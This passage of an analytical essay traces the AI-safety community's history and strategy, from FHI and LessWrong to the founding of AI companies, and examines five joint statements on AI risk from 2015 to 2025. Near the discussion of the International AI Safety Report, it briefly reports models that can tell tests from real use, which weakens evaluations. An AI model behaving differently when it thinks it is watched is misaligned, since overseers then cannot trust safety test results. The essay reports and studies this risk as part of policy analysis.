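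Legg later co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google eventually bought. He had no AI company to defend when he wrote his comment, so his later job can't explain his opinion, although he may already have hoped to build powerful AI. He and Yudkowsky both took the danger seriously but wanted different remedies, and they disagreed before money was involved.

### Oxford, LessWrong and effective altruism

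Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also belonged to the Extropians, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, paid for its first three years. Anders Sandberg, another Extropian, was one of Bostrom's first hires. After Oxford closed the institute in 2024, Sandberg wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warned readers that it would "not be unbiased, nor complete".

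FHI spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement and made AI a major focus only around 2010. Bostrom was writing a book about threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014.

FHI also started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006. The forum LessWrong grew out of that blog and Yudkowsky's long series of posts on reasoning, morality and AI. Its regulars, who became known as rationalists, tried to improve their own thinking and took the danger from AI seriously earlier than most people. Many of them also joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, using numbers where possible. Toby Ord, one of its founders, worked at FHI.

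Everyone in the early AI-risk community could meet everyone else. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, presented at FHI's January 2011 conference, where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated. Van Dyke and Amos put social ties first among the conditions for a coalition, and this community had many. These ties helped people hire, fund and introduce one another, but did not produce agreement about what to do. Distrust between strangers can't explain these early splits, because the people involved knew each other well.

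### Whether to found AI companies

Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first funding. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's book about the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, where Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. By 2011 the summit drew about 1,000 people, and the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the organisation as a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors.

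In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a blogger with many rationalist readers, tried to explain why people who feared AI would want to build it. He guessed that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under careful leaders, who could then check their work without rushing because nobody was close behind. Hassabis has talked of pausing as superintelligence approached, so that the world's best mathematicians could study the system. Legg told TIME that he made a point of discussing the risks with job applicants.

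OpenAI is harder to fit into that account. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded it as a non-profit in 2015. Altman had called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and OpenAI's founding statement said that human-level AI could do society immense good or immense damage. But Alexander pointed out that a second laboratory probably started a race with the first, and said he still hadn't worked out what the founders were thinking. He suggested, as one possibility, that Altman feared the rich would use AI to replace all labour and keep the gains, and saw a non-profit as protection against that.

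Effective altruists then tried to influence OpenAI from inside. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, granted it $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board. In 2021 some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which they presented as the more careful company. Anthropic soon raised $580 million, and Alexander says most of this came from rationalists and effective altruists convinced by that pitch. About $500 million of it came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors.

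Those who joined these companies expected to do more for safety inside them than outside, while their critics thought each new company simply added a competitor. Landau-Taylor (2025) made the harshest version of this criticism in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium magazine. He argued that AI-risk campaigners had done more than almost anyone to accelerate AI, by convincing entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful. He recalled asking the head of MIRI and another leading rationalist in 2013 whether raising awareness might backfire in this way, and said that both thought it plausible and neither argued that the benefits would be larger.

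That account is a critic's memory of a conversation 12 years earlier. Readers on LessWrong also attacked the essay when it appeared there, one of them mainly for its treatment of forecasting. But Landau-Taylor's hostile account isn't the only source, since Alexander, who is sympathetic to the community, gives much the same history of how the companies began. That history alone doesn't establish Landau-Taylor's conclusion about acceleration, because someone else might have built similar systems a year or two later, and there is no way to test whether they would have.

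Founding statements are also poor evidence of motive, because sincere and cynical founders would have written similar announcements. The companies needed recruits and investors, and in these circles both wanted to hear about caution.

For several years the wider movement helped AI laboratories hire. According to Landau-Taylor, from 2015 effective altruism conferences invited the heads of these laboratories to speak and recruit. In 2022 some of the most prominent people worried about AI began to criticise the laboratories publicly. The recruiting became contentious but didn't stop altogether.

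### Whether theory or experiment would solve alignment

From 2013 to 2018 MIRI concentrated on basic mathematical problems that seemed relevant to alignment. This fitted Yudkowsky's 2002 conclusion that, if the first serious mistake could kill everyone, people should understand a powerful AI before building it, and couldn't gain that understanding by building one to see what it did. Legg had answered that safety research without a concrete design would overlook important things, which was already an argument for working on real systems.

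Other researchers began to experiment. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI staff were among the first people to do empirical work on alignment. After a period there, Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers. Owain Evans helped create a widely used test of whether models give truthful answers.

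The choice of method also affected where people worked. A mathematician can study an idealised AI anywhere, but someone who wants to experiment on the most advanced models needs access to them. Alexander noted that the companies gave their safety teams good funding and the latest models. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. A researcher could therefore join an AI company because of a belief about how science makes progress, and outsiders could not distinguish this from joining for the money.

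MIRI tried more engineering-heavy research from 2017, as its leaders came to think smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. By 2020 they doubted that their work or anyone else's in the field would succeed in time. They thought nobody had a solution, neither the mathematicians nor the experimenters, which is a reason to stop building AI, but researchers who believed their experiments were making progress had a reason to continue.

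Big Picture AI Safety asked 17 experts in 2024 what mistakes the field had made, and one of their main complaints was "overly theoretical argumentation". Experimental work was well established by then, so the experts were speaking with hindsight.

### Whether slowing AI was thinkable

Outsiders often asked Alexander why people who feared extinction didn't fight the companies that might cause it. In his 2022 essay, he compared the situation to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and then defended the arrangement.

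He expected a shaming campaign to hurt the companies most easily shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lead to pass to firms that cared less about safety, or to China. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he conceded that a 30-year delay might change the answer. He thought safety researchers could also lose their jobs and their access to models, and that AI researchers in general, who were then neutral or friendly towards safety work, might become as hostile to it as Texas oilmen are to environmentalists.

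Alexander was more open to regulation. He considered an alliance with trade unions, conservatives hostile to technology, civil libertarians and campaigners for fair algorithms. He also considered rules that the largest companies would welcome because the rules would burden smaller rivals. But when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him somebody else was working on it or that it might be a secret.

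Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, addressed his reasons in December 2022. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, had noticed a "quasi-taboo" on the subject of slowing AI down. She observed that people who had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI dismissed persuading others not to build a bad one as too ambitious. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and a strep A vaccine, whose human trials American regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s.

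Her most useful argument is about races, in which she imagines two players each deciding whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds gives up one unit. If only one player builds and everyone survives, the builder takes ten units from the other. If building causes extinction, both lose ten units, in addition to any unit they gave up to build. The table shows one player's average result at three probabilities of extinction.

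| Chance of extinction if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

When there is no danger of extinction, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in an ordinary arms race. When extinction is certain, waiting is always better. At a 50% chance of extinction, each player should copy the other, because building gives a payoff of −6 rather than −10 if the rival builds, but −1 rather than 0 if the rival waits. With these payoffs, a player should always build when the chance of extinction is below 45%, copy the rival between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%.

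Ten units is far too small a loss to assign to extinction, as Grace recognised. Suppose the loss is 1,000 units instead. A player whose rival is waiting should now wait too, unless the chance of extinction is below about 1%. But if the rival is certain to build, the player should still build at any chance up to 90%, because in this model a second builder adds no danger. So two people can agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks the rival would hold back and the other doesn't. Alexander worried about Facebook and China as rivals that would build anyway.

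Grace also tried a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one version, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and careless AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because half of the benefit of safety work reaches the rival, who will probably finish first. She thought her models were probably not very good, but better than the intuitions people used to justify racing.

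Grace also objected to the language of the debate. Alexander had asked whether to keep or betray an alliance with the companies, and others spoke of "defecting" against friends who worked on AI. Grace replied that nobody has a right to endanger the world, so asking people to slow down is not a betrayal. She also questioned who "we" referred to. Even if safety researchers would lose access to the companies by opposing them, many other people had an interest in the outcome and no such access to lose.

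Grace had already discussed Alexander's essay in an interview with Michael Trazzi, and Alexander wrote that he wasn't sure she was really arguing against him. Both took regulation and agreements with China seriously, and they differed more over where to begin. Alexander started from a friendly relationship and asked what harm breaking it would do, while Grace first asked why anyone who expected a catastrophe would leave the obvious response unexamined.

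Her essay also lists motives that people seldom put in a strategy paper. Some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others disliked sounding like Luddites, found the research fascinating or didn't want a conflict. Some of these motives had come up in her conversations, and others were her impressions. Her list suggests that the published reasons were incomplete, but it doesn't show how many people had such motives or whether they determined what anyone did.

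### From quiet influence to public warning

Before 2023 most AI-risk groups tried to persuade researchers, executives and officials, and made little effort to build public support. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), which argues for a broader movement, their main reason was fear that publicity about superintelligence would make companies and governments want it. The founding of OpenAI gave some support to this fear, since it was partly inspired by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

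They also feared losing the people they most needed to persuade. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that a push for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She notes that Yudkowsky had worried that spreading fear would alienate the leading laboratories.

His plan from 2000 had also relied on a small, sympathetic audience, because he wanted to stop the public from interfering with AI. The fear that publicity would speed AI up came later. The habit of talking mainly to technical people therefore came before the safety argument for it. That habit may have made the argument easier to accept, but the documents don't show whether it did.

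Some people in the community did speak out. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, and scientists and entrepreneurs signed a well-known open letter on AI the same year. Sandberg says that outreach to the public, policymakers and entrepreneurs was part of FHI's ethos. But informing people through a bestseller or a briefing is different from asking them to organise, and no protest movement followed.

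MIRI changed course after its leaders lost confidence in alignment research. In 2021 and 2022 it published several pessimistic assessments and its staff's debates with other alignment researchers. After ChatGPT got the public talking about AI, MIRI shifted much of its work in 2023 to warning a broad audience. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die. MIRI's call for a halt followed from that claim.

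The old objection to publicity, that it could set off a race, had also weakened by then because several large companies were already racing. MIRI also had less to lose by speaking publicly than a group with staff inside those companies. A change in circumstances can change a group's strategy even if its view of the danger stays the same. MIRI's circumstances and its view had both changed, so its turn to the public doesn't show which mattered more.

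Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI outside the old institutions in 2023, and Holly Elmore founded its American branch. Public warnings also reached people who had never been part of the rationalist world. John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI before he came across Yudkowsky's article. He now runs a non-profit that explains the risk of extinction to the public.

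Some insiders came to regret the earlier reticence. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and was one of the 17 experts interviewed in 2024, thought the field had put too much effort into fundraising and private deals and too little into its public image. He said outsiders would find it hard to know how far to trust people whose stated motives so often led them to act as power-seekers would. Daniel Filan, another of the 17, compared the situation to people worried about climate change having founded the three largest oil companies.

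### How funders made policy organisations alike

Funders influenced this community's work before it had any AI policy organisations. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, on human enhancement. Sandberg reproduces a complaint from an FHI member on LessWrong that the institute had too little unrestricted money, so it had to chase academic grants and do work it considered less relevant. This is better evidence of a funder's effect than most, because it was written at the time by someone affected.

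Money from private donors later let FHI follow its own interests, which by then included AI. Ough describes a gift from Musk as the first major funding for AI safety work. Open Philanthropy became FHI's biggest donor and also supports the magazine that published Ough's history.

*Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, traces the policy organisations to a small group of effective altruists and rationalists who took AI seriously when few others did. The organisations had very few funders, mainly Open Philanthropy and for a time FTX. New staff also came by a few routes, mostly from leading English-speaking universities and often with encouragement from careers advisers such as 80,000 Hours. Leicht thinks the concentration of funding also shaped the organisations themselves, since the same funders decided which ones should exist and founders copied designs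 that had already worked.

Leicht says a typical organisation did research, publicised it and then used it to lobby. Most took similar positions and seldom disagreed in public. He doesn't think this was improper, and he calls the early years an astounding success. But he argues that this approach let one organisation's mistake damage the reputation of all, and he would prefer more variety to a single movement.

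Landau-Taylor says members of what seems to be the same community "vehemently disagree". Some want laws requiring AI models to pass safety tests, while others think such tests would give false reassurance about much more dangerous future systems. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, and others want a treaty with China.

Both descriptions can be right, because they cover different sets of people. Leicht describes policy organisations that shared funders and recruits. Landau-Taylor includes Yudkowsky, PauseAI and people connected to the companies, and the sharpest disagreements were between these people and the policy organisations. The quarrel with AI ethics researchers involved people outside both sets. This reading fits Leicht's own account, in which small fringe groups did the confrontational public campaigning while money and skilled staff went to the policy organisations.

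It is less clear that the funders made the organisations alike. Leicht says that in 2021 the people starting them already shared the same unusual views about AI, and a grantmaker with those views would naturally have supported them. The founders might have written similar proposals even if 20 different donors had funded them. Leicht also gives only an observer's impression of how alike the organisations were and does not count their positions. Applications from before and after a grant would be a better test, particularly if they showed a founder dropping a demand for a pause to get the money.

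## Joint statements from 2015 to 2025: what they said, who signed and who refused

Researchers, executives and campaigners signed five joint statements about advanced AI between 2015 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute organised four of them and the Center for AI Safety organised the other. The wording and date of each are fixed, so the statements are better evidence of what people would say in public at the time than later recollections are.

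| Statement | Claim | Request | Who signed | Who did not | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | AI is advancing steadily, with huge potential benefits and some pitfalls | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 people, including laboratory heads, professors and AI-risk writers | No leading Western laboratory was missing | Elon Musk gave $10 million for research |
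| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth | 23 guidelines for research, ethics and long-term risk | 5,720 people, many of them AI researchers | Up to 10% of attendees opposed or did not support any given principle | California endorsed the principles |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories are in an out-of-control race | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 people, including Musk and heads of smaller AI companies | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | No pause |
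| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI poses a risk of human extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority | More than 350 people at first, mostly academics, with the heads of all three companies | Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist | Governments held an AI safety summit in November |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence raises concerns from lost jobs to extinction | Prohibit it until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 people, including scientists, clergy, politicians and celebrities | Heads of the leading American AI companies | No prohibition |

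The number of signatures is less informative than who signed, and the totals are hard to compare because the lists stayed open for different lengths of time. The research letter had just over 70 signers in its first days, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Nearly 7,000 had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter. The 2025 statement had more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of its launch on 22 October, according to the Future of Life Institute. A later figure of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's list of open letters now gives 134,015.

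### The research letter and the Asilomar principles

The research letter followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Its signers recommended more research on keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial" as they became more capable. They wrote about avoiding "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists signers who later took opposite sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and all three founders of DeepMind. None of them had to give anything up. A researcher who wanted more funding, an executive who wanted a good reputation and someone who expected a catastrophe could all support more research.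 The signers also got some of what they asked for. Within days, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants, which the institute would administer.

Two years later the institute sought a more detailed statement at a conference in Asilomar, California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected many opinions about how to manage AI, condensed them into a list of principles and surveyed the attendees before they arrived. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions of one. The organisers then polled all the participants on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

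That is a demanding threshold for a single principle, but the share of participants who agreed with the whole list could have been far below 90%. If exactly 90% supported each principle and the same people objected every time, 90% would accept all 23. If objections to different principles were independent, only about 9% would, because 0.9 to the power of 23 is about 0.09. It is even possible that every participant objected to at least one principle. The organisers' figures don't show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

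Some people also supported the same principle for nearly opposite reasons. The nineteenth principle recommends avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who runs a computer security laboratory at the University of Louisville, endorsed the principle because he thought people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Their agreement was incompletely theorised, in Sunstein's sense, and fragile, since they would probably have disagreed as soon as anyone asked them what to prepare for.

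The principles on superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) leave room for most later positions. One would permit superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", which someone building it could cite as easily as someone trying to stop it. Another would put "strict safety and control measures" on AI that improves itself. Neither specifies who should act or by when. The institute's policy director was more specific in September 2026, calling in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

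California later adopted a resolution supporting the principles, and AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) records it among the state's AI measures. Such a resolution endorses values and does not regulate anyone.

### The pause letter and the people behind its signatures

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It begins by citing the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care, and says that nobody was doing so. It calls on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

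The letter called for laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause. It also lists seven longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and funding for safety research. Its reasons range from propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people.

Few signers of the pause letter had any part in its wording. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. The text leaked early, and some people maliciously added false names before the institute tightened its checks.

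The first 1,100 or so signers included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Many AI ethics researchers criticised the letter for neglecting present harms. Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought the letter asked for too little. The people who didn't sign therefore included some who wanted no pause and at least one who wanted a much longer one.

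The signers disagreed with one another almost as much. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signers that spring, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), reported that almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter mentions. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons were wrong.

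They signed anyway because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others doubted that any letter would restrain a developer but hoped this one would alert politicians.

About a quarter of the people the students contacted replied, and they may have been unusually thoughtful or keen to explain themselves. Even so, the replies show that a signature on the pause letter is poor evidence that someone expected extinction or even wanted a pause. The institute said at the time that it was fine for signers not to agree with everything.

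According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. It may also have done harm. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, an essay on his widely read AI blog, Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that he had declined to sign in 2023 but was glad at first that the letter existed, a reaction he came to regret. For years afterwards, he wrote, opponents used the letter to mock anyone who worried about future AI, as though all of them had wanted that pause. If he is right, a failed request can harm people who never made it, but he doesn't measure how often this happened.

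### Twenty-two words about extinction

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It contains no timetable, no definition of AI and no claim about who is responsible for the risk.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* introduces its single sentence as a "succinct statement" meant to open up discussion, because the organisers thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It was also meant to create common knowledge, so that people would know others were worried and know that everyone else knew it too. A researcher who privately feared extinction in early 2023 might have assumed that her colleagues would think her a crank. Seeing their names on a list would change that, and they would have fewer reasons not to sign a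 short text.

Including remedies would have created many such reasons. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said at the time that a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message. The pause letter's specific request had just put off many people. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had not signed that letter but did sign the 22-word statement. Mowshowitz also signed the statement, which he called "a very good sentence".

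LeCun did not sign the May 2023 statement, though he had signed the 2015 research letter. He regards today's language models as a technological dead end and has called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of the dangers of human-level AI while building it. His refusal is easier to interpret than most because he openly rejects the statement's claim.

Most signers were academics with no company to protect. Some readers suspected the company heads of wanting regulation that would shut out smaller competitors, but that motive can't explain most of the signatures. Still, the academics also gave up very little by signing, because a professor could sign without changing anything about her own work.

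The *International AI Safety Report* takes a different approach to disagreement. It describes what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well existing safeguards work, but neither edition recommends any policy. Governments commissioned the report after their first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

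Contributors to the report don't have to agree on one claim either. On losing control of AI, for instance, the 2025 edition records that some experts consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. People asked to sign the 22 words could only accept or refuse them, but a contributor to the report can insist on adding a sentence about the evidence for her view.

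Much of that evidence doesn't point to an obvious policy. The 2026 edition describes models that can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which makes test results less trustworthy. One government might demand stricter tests in response, while another might decide that tests are too unreliable to write into law. Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2025 call for a prohibition, but the report he chairs doesn't recommend policies, and readers who reject all three statements can still use it.

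The Center for AI Safety has since backed *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a Team Human petition led by popular YouTube creators, and promises to deliver it to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signers call for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

### The call for a prohibition, and Tegmark's two camps

The October 2025 statement is also one sentence, but it makes a request. Many signatories came from outside AI, including Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The right-wing broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice both signed. Soares signed too, although he said he would have written it differently.

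None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed, though Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, says he personally invited all of them. In a LessWrong essay, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Tegmark used their absence to argue that people who call themselves part of the AI safety community had divided into two camps.

Tegmark described Camp A as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Both camps had signed the extinction statement, and Tegmark welcomed the new statement because it separated them. He thought most people, including senior decision-makers,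 still believed they could only be for AI or against it.

He also thought the camps differed on regulation, with Camp A tending to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B wanting binding standards like those for medicines, which companies may not sell until regulators approve them. That part of his account has become less accurate. By September 2026, according to ABC News, Amodei and Altman both welcomed government regulation, so a company head can evidently support binding rules while continuing to build more powerful AI.

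Several people who replied to Tegmark disliked the division into camps. One agreed that the disagreement was real but worried that asking which "side" people were on would turn their opinions into identities. Another pointed to climate change in the United States, where party loyalty came to matter more than evidence. A member of PauseAI said he belonged in Camp B but wanted to cooperate with people at Anthropic who had weighed the same considerations differently. He thought some of them could reasonably sign the statement.

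Others thought the division was overdue. One commenter said Tegmark was dissolving a "conflationary alliance" of people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who wanted to build it. Critch's term seems to fit the community's public image in 2023, when members understood the word "safety" differently. It fits the signers of the extinction statement less well, since Yudkowsky and Altman already knew that they disagreed.

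People also argued about whether there was a third group outside Tegmark's two camps. Some people said they were unsure whether anyone could stop the race or make superintelligence safe under race conditions, so they supported work on both. One critic called that position fake and said hardly anyone with money or influence acted on it. Another commenter replied that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, appeared to, because it funded both technical safety research and work towards international agreements.

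### Five objections to signing, and the replies

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said he wouldn't sign because the statement was vague and hard to put into practice. He argued that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to work on superintelligence as distinct from AI in general. The organisers' texts partly support him. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the Future of Life Institute's press release uses "most". A system that significantly outperformed everyone on 70% of such tasks would meet only the press release's definition.

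Signers also disagreed about what they had asked for. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Tegmark said experts wanted to ban a race to superintelligence. Each could defend his reading, since the prohibition would end once its two conditions were met, but a legislator drafting a law would have to know which reading to follow.

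Tegmark replied that political will comes before legal detail. People first agreed that there should be laws against child pornography, he wrote, and experts then worked out who counted as a child. In a separate exchange he made the same point about child labour. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. That seems right, because nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas people already knew what a working child looked like even if they argued about the age limit.

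Barak feared that a prohibition would lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which he thought would be terrible for safety. Ball worried that enforcing a worldwide prohibition would take an organisation with almost unchecked power. One commenter replied to Barak that the statement doesn't mention laws or enforcement. He pointed out that biologists stopped some genetic experiments in the 1970s without a law, and that journalists don't name victims of sexual assault even where they legally could. Those examples show that norms can work, but the biologists were a small group without billions of dollars invested in carrying on. A norm also does little about the secret projects Barak feared.

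Mowshowitz, replying to Ball, didn't accept that the only choices were a global authority and building superintelligence as soon as possible. He thought people could make it known that they opposed building it that fast without endorsing a global authority. Scott Alexander also defended stating a goal before choosing a method. This is much the same disagreement as the one about definitions. Ball judged the statement by the policies that might follow from it, while its defenders thought it would help people find out how many others shared their concern.

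**Public support.** One commenter who had signed the extinction statement said he would happily sign the 2025 text if it ended after the condition about scientific consensus. He objected to the further requirement of "strong public buy-in" because the public had once opposed smallpox vaccination and seat-belt laws. Someone replied that the condition only requires some way for humanity to have a say, not necessarily a referendum. The commenter agreed but thought a poll or vote was the most likely way to do it.

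The condition about safety also lost the organisers support, at least by Ball's account. He said he objected to the part about proving safety because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it, and that he would have stayed silent if the text had said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent. Still, these reactions show how hard it is to draft even one sentence that everybody will sign, because a clause that reassures some readers can give others a reason to refuse.

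Someone at one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would sign if he weren't afraid it would hurt his career. Barak encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign, and said he didn't believe OpenAI would punish them. He suggested asking staff who had publicly supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, whether they had suffered for it, and said that as far as he knew none had. Others replied that he couldn't speak for future managers or employers, and he accepted this.

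Tegmark's solution was to let people sign conditionally. An employee could email him to say "I'll sign this if N others from my company do" and choose the number herself. Suppose four employees each want at least five colleagues to sign with them, and seven others each want at least ten. All eleven can sign, because each would have ten colleagues on the list. If one of the seven changes her mind, the other six have only nine colleagues on the list, so they withdraw. The remaining four then have only three colleagues each, so they withdraw too. The statement loses all eleven signatures from the company, although ten of the employees still support it.

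Many of a company's employees could therefore agree with the statement privately even if none of them has signed it. The scheme could reveal that agreement if enough people used it, though they would have to trust Tegmark with their names. It would not persuade someone like Barak, who disagrees with the statement.

Another commenter complained that Tegmark didn't understand his position. He wanted people to pursue global coordination but also prepare in case the race continues, and he thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop unilaterally. The statement doesn't ask any company to stop alone, because a prohibition would also cover its rivals. In principle, he could sign it and keep working at a careful company until the prohibition took effect. His objection is stronger against Tegmark's division of people into camps, since he wants a coordinated halt if one is possible and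 a careful leader if it isn't. He resembles a player in Katja Grace's model who waits if the rival will wait and builds if the rival will build.

### What changed between the signatures and the refusals

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement about extinction in 2023, but their companies' leaders declined to support a prohibition in 2025. They may accept the danger and reject the remedy, but other changes in those two and a half years could also explain the difference. AI models became far more capable and the companies far more valuable. Donald Trump returned to the White House with a policy of staying ahead of China. The two statements also had different organisers, and a company head might have trusted the Center for AI Safety but resented the Future of Life Institute for the pause letter.

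These causes are hard to separate in Musk's case. He signed the institute's pause letter in March 2023, announced his own AI company that July and was not among the signers in 2025. The institute organised both statements, so distrust of a new organiser can't explain the change. His commercial interest had grown, which fits the theory that companies' interests limit what their leaders ask for. But the proposal had also changed from a six-month pause to a prohibition with no end date, and someone with no money at stake might support the pause and refuse the prohibition.

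Mowshowitz thought it would be interesting to ask the signers of the extinction statement to reaffirm it. Because the 22 words would be the same, a company head who refused would have changed his mind about the danger or about the consequences of mentioning it. One who reaffirmed the statement but refused to sign the call for a prohibition would be objecting to something about the later text or the people promoting it.

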